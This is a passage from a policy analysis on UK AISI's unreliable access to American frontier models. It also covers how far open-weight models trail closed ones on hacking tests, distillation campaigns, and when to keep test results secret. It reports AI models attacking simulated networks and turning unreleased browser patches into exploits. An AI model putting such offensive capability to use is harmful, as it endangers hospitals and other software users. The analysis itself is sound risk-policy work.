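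Others concluded that the institute's position was never secure. *Britain can’t ban its way to AI power* (Dacombe, 2026) describes the institute's earlier access as a form of patronage that depended on American companies and, officials suspected, the US government. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a policy organisation, called any British AI strategy that relies on UK AISI beyond the next two years "unserious". Cavanaugh and Camilleri are more optimistic about the institute but also think it can no longer take privileged access for granted.

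The US government can clearly revoke access, since it restricted access twice in four months and published no promise about the future when it reversed course. Britain can still benefit a great deal from access that is withdrawn only rarely and briefly. But it is uncertain whether the United States will withdraw access when a model is most dangerous, which is when it has the most reason to go first and its allies most need to prepare.

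The next American model that is much better at hacking should help to settle this. If UK AISI receives it while CAISI is still testing, what happened in September was probably a lapse. If UK AISI has to wait until US agencies finish, the unnamed official was describing a lasting policy. The testing of Mythos 5.2 doesn't settle the question, because UK AISI's public account doesn't show whether the American review had ended when British testing began.

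### Four ways to make access more reliable

Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, argues that an institute that relies on companies to volunteer "has no teeth" and that governments should make independent testing mandatory. A British law would help when a company is merely reluctant, but much less against an American order, because the developer would have to break one country's law or the other's. The Commons committee also acknowledges that most leading developers are based outside Britain's jurisdiction. Britain could make testing a condition of selling a model there, but this would not have given it access to Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic was not offering that model to British customers.

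UK AISI could ask developers to promise access in a contract instead of relying on goodwill. A contract can't override an export control, but the September measure was only a request, and a binding promise to Britain would have given a company a respectable reason to decline it. The contract could also require the company to tell UK AISI when it is withholding a model and to grant access on the day any US review ends. Microsoft has gone further by promising its European customers that it will go to court if a government orders it to suspend services. An AI developer that wants US government contracts might still prefer to please the White House and pay whatever penalty its agreement with UK AISI set.

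A treaty could bind the US government to let allied institutes test American models, which would deal with both orders and requests. But negotiations could take years, while new models arrive every few months. The United States would also probably insist on an exception for national security, the reason it gave for both restrictions in 2026. Even so, a treaty could require notice and a written explanation, which Britain did not get under the memorandum.

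A British frontier model would give UK AISI full access to at least one system, including its weights, and no foreign government could revoke that access. But testing it would not show what the newest American model could do to a British hospital's network. Building a competitive model would also cost far more than testing one, and RUSI doubts that such projects bring full independence. The main benefit might be bargaining power, as it was when Britain built its own atomic bomb.

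| Remedy | Against an order like June's | Against a request like September's |
|---|---|---|
| Legal powers over companies | Weak, because US law could forbid what British law requires | Useful for models sold in Britain |
| Direct contracts | Weak, because an order overrides them | Useful, if the company is willing to refuse Washington |
| Treaty | Strong, unless the United States invokes a security exception | Strong, with the same limit |
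| Domestic models | Protects access to those models only | Protects access to those models only |

UK AISI could also reduce its need for early access. Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that it help British testing firms grow and that it research neglected problems, such as how to identify and trace AI agents. Those are sensible uses of its staff, but they wouldn't replace advance warning of a dangerous model.

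A standing exemption would be quicker than any of the four. When Commerce eased the order in June, its letter exempted "entities identified in Annex A", as quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic’s Mythos But Major Questions Remain*. The department could keep a similar list of allied institutes that would be automatically exempt from any future control. The White House could name the same institutes as trusted partners under its testing framework and fix the number of days between American and allied access. A later administration could cancel both arrangements, but it would have to do so openly, and until then UK AISI would know when to expect each model.

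## Whether restricted sharing slows the spread of capabilities

Restricting results to a list of trusted institutes slows the spread of capabilities only if outsiders can't soon get the same capabilities another way. They can wait for an open-weight model to catch up, train their own model on a stronger model's answers, make the discovery themselves, or steal it. Secrecy therefore delays them only until the fastest of these routes works, even if the institutes could have kept the secret for years.

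### How far open-weight models trail

Keeping secret how a closed model breaks into company networks is much less useful once anyone can download a model that does the same. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates how long open-weight models take to catch up. The institute gave open-weight and closed models the same tests, looked for a leading closed model that had done about as well as each open-weight one, and counted the months between their release dates.

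The first test was a set of 70 short tasks, ranging from some a data analyst might manage to others that need ten years' experience in cyber security. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, matched the best closed models of four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4-Pro was five months behind. The second test was the 32-step attack on a simulated company network that UK AISI had also given to Mythos Preview. GLM-5.2 got as far in this attack as a closed model nearly seven months older.

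That gives a gap of 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The range fits GLM-5.2 better than V4-Pro. On the simulated network, V4-Pro did worse than a seven-month-old closed model that was not among the leaders. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because they come from only a few simulations. It also made no special effort to draw out the open models' full ability, so the true gap may be slightly smaller.

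The institute cautioned that open-weight models might not repeat the large jump in hacking ability that Mythos Preview made in April. Mantell and Stewart report in *The Epoch Brief* (2026) that by October GLM-5.3 had nearly matched Mythos Preview on a combined index of cyber tests, scoring 160 against 165. They estimate the lag at six to seven months but warn that some scores rest on only a few tests.

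The gap is shorter for general ability. The research group Epoch AI found that it averaged four months in the first part of 2026. Raschka (2026) used a different index in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* and found that the best open-weight model on 3 December matched a closed model released 93 days earlier.

| Source | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| AISI | GLM-5.2 on short hacking tasks | 4 months |
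| AISI | GLM-5.2 on a simulated network | Just under 7 months |
| Mantell and Stewart | GLM-5.3 on a cyber index | 6 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Leading open-weight models on a general index | 4 months on average |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro on a general index | 93 days |

The length of the gap also depends on whether catching up means succeeding once or matching average performance. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 completed the simulated network attack once in 10 attempts, about three months after Mythos Preview became the first model to do it. But Kimi K3 reached only step 17 on average, while the strongest American models reached 28.5. In 41 tests of writing exploits, it never managed to run its own code on the target, while the strongest models did so about 20 times. For a criminal who needs only one success in ten attempts,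 the gap is shorter than the average scores suggest.

Closed models have since moved further ahead. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulation with stronger security and no planted way in. Both models, with their cyber safeguards off, broke into it in every completed run. If open-weight models stay 4 to 7 months behind, one could do the same in the first half of 2027.

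These gaps are measured between public releases. Raschka notes that developers may have had equally good private models earlier, so a secret from pre-deployment testing could last somewhat longer. But the gaps exist mostly because companies guard their weights and competitors need time and chips to catch up. The institutes' silence about test results probably accounts for only a small part of them.

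### Distillation

Distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's answers, can pass on some of a closed model's skills while its weights stay secret. Developers usually collect the answers through the stronger model's online interface, as Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* explains. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation, reports that researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and turned them into 10,750 training examples in two languages for one of Alibaba's models.

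On 8 September 2026, the NSA, the FBI and CISA issued an advisory accusing Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. The advisory names six companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, and calls distillation "the core" of their development strategy, according to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models*. The agencies say the companies hide their requests by spreading them over many accounts, cloud providers and resellers. In February, Anthropic reported 16 million exchanges with Claude through 24,000 fraudulent accounts, according to Lawfare. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a busy legitimate customer could easily match.

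China's commerce ministry called the allegations groundless. It described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies use too, as Chen and Li reported in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (2026).

Most people accept that Chinese developers distil American models, but they disagree about how much it helps. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms and data. Just Security quotes Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of the security company CrowdStrike, calling it "part of the reason" for China's rapid progress. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) argues that answers from frontier models are a very efficient way to start teaching a model to reason, but that Chinese laboratories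 would not slow down much without them.

The number of exchanges indicates how badly the companies wanted the answers, but it doesn't measure how much the answers improved their models. The advisory alleges that Moonshot distilled 18 American models, including Anthropic's Fable 5, for two of its own, Kimi K2 and Kimi K3. But Fable 5 was available to the public for only about 18 days before Kimi K3's release on 16 July, because the June export order took it offline for a time. Fable 5 could therefore have affected only the end of Kimi K3's training, although older American models could have contributed earlier.

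This disagreement affects how long a lead would last. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (2026), tilmanr and Schaeffer separate the abilities China develops with its own chips, staff and data from those it gets from the United States. If most come from the United States, Chinese progress should slow when American companies slow down or guard their models better, but if most are developed in China, the gap will close anyway. American companies may not be able to cut off the supply of answers used to train other models completely, since Lambert points out in *How distillation is used today* that good open-weight models can now provide them.

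Distillation requires only an account, so an institute can't prevent it by keeping test results secret. Keeping a model off general sale, as Anthropic did with Mythos, makes distillation harder. Sharing information about distillation campaigns within a restricted circle of allies could also slow the spread of capabilities. The American agencies want governments, companies and allied nations to share such information. British and American companies that compared suspicious accounts might recognise a network that each had seen only part of. If they published the warning signs, the people running the accounts would know what to change.

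### Independent discovery and theft

Two developers can also make the same discovery at almost the same time. Suppose one company's model finds a much faster way to solve a famous logic problem, and a rival's model independently finds the same method ten days later. The first company would gain only ten days over that rival by keeping its result secret.

Secrecy would delay a developer with a weaker model for longer, because that developer might need many more months to find the same result on its own. Different people are likely to find the same flaws in popular software independently, because many of them are looking with similar tools. Independent discovery is less likely for a jailbreak that depends on the private details of one company's filters.

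Theft is harder to measure because victims may never notice it. In 2024 the Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer for stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Mahmood warned in written testimony to a House committee in April 2026 that Chinese companies and state-backed operatives were using increasingly aggressive methods. An institute's secrecy does not stop theft from a developer, but it limits the number of places where a thief could find the institute's own jailbreaks and test questions.

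### What a delay is worth

A simple calculation helps to show when the remaining delay is worth having. The benefit is the delay gained times the harm avoided in each month of delay. The cost is the protection lost by people outside the circle, which grows for as long as the institutes keep the result from them:

Net benefit = (months of delay × harm avoided per month) − (months of secrecy × protection lost per month)

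Suppose UK AISI finds an unpatched flaw in database software that hospitals use. The numbers here are invented. If the institute published the flaw, criminals would exploit it immediately and do £10 million of extra damage a month. If it stayed quiet, they would find the flaw themselves after three months, so secrecy would prevent £30 million of damage.

But a few attackers already know about the flaw. Hospitals outside the circle would have disconnected the database if warned. Without a warning, they lose £4 million a month, or £12 million over three months, which leaves a net benefit of £18 million.

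The restriction becomes harmful overall if the institutes keep it in place for too long. After the third month criminals know about the flaw anyway, so further secrecy prevents no damage, while the excluded hospitals keep losing £4 million a month. The net benefit disappears after seven and a half months, and after a year the restriction has done £18 million more harm than good. In practice the hospitals' losses would rise once more criminals knew about the flaw, so the benefit would disappear sooner. An institute should therefore set a date for lifting each restriction, based on when outsiders are likely to have the result.

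The delay is the hardest of these numbers to estimate. For a model's abilities, the lag between closed and open-weight models gives a rough guide. For software flaws, the institutes could measure how often two teams working independently report the same flaw, and how much time passes between their reports.

### How leaks depend on the size of the circle

A leak ends the delay early. If each member independently had a hypothetical 5% chance of leaking a given result in a year, a group of five would have about a 77% chance (0.95^5) of keeping it secret for the year, and a group of ten would have about a 60% chance.

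| Members | Chance of keeping a secret for 3 months | For 1 year | For 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 97% | 90% | 60% |
| 5 | 94% | 77% | 28% |
| 10 | 88% | 60% | 8% |

A large group is much more likely to keep a short-lived secret than a long-lived one. In the hospital example, expanding the group from five members to ten raises the chance of a leak within three months by about six percentage points. If leaks come halfway through on average, each one wastes £15 million of the benefit, so the extra risk costs about £0.9 million. If the five new members' hospitals were together losing £1 million a month for lack of a warning, telling them would save £3 million over the three months. But a group of ten would almost certainly leak a private set of test questions that had to stay secret for five years.

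Real leaks are not independent. Suppose all the members store the secret on one shared system, and it can leak only through a break-in there. If the yearly chance of a break-in is 5%, the chance of keeping the secret for a year is 95%, however many members there are. But one breach exposes everything on the system, much as Edward Snowden exposed documents from several Five Eyes partners at once.

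A determined adversary makes large circles riskier than the table suggests. An intelligence service that fails at one institute can try the next, so in almost every year when at least one member is vulnerable, it may succeed. If no two members ever leaked in the same year, their risks would add up, and the chance of keeping a secret for a year would be 75% with five members and 50% with ten.

### Which results are worth delaying

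A delay of months is useful for an unpatched flaw because it gives the software's developer time to write a fix and get it to users.

Software users remain at risk after a security fix becomes public, until they receive it. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) describes a test in which GLM-5.3 was given security fixes for Firefox that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users. The model turned them into working attacks on six versions of the browser, at about $1,000 each. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) add in *The Epoch Brief* that the model worked without human help in an offline test, and that the researchers could not repeat the result with Chrome. Because anyone can download GLM-5.3, restricting access to closed models no longer prevents this kind of attack. Developers would gain more by shortening the time between publishing a fix and delivering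 it.

A general testing method, such as a way to check transcripts for errors in marking, is worth releasing immediately. Suppose attackers have little use for the method, so secrecy prevents only £0.1 million of harm a month, while the mistakes other testers make without it cost £1 million a month. Three months of secrecy would then cause £2.7 million more harm than it prevents.

Tools that make a model better at hacking, which no patch can make harmless, are harder to judge because restricting them helps only if defenders use the delay. AISI describes the open-weight gap as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to prepare. If hospitals and banks in allied countries use the tools to find and repair their own weaknesses within those 4 to 7 months, the restriction will have prevented real damage. If they don't, the same attacks will come a few months later. Hospitals in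 other countries get no head start, because they and their attackers get access to a capable open-weight model on the same day.
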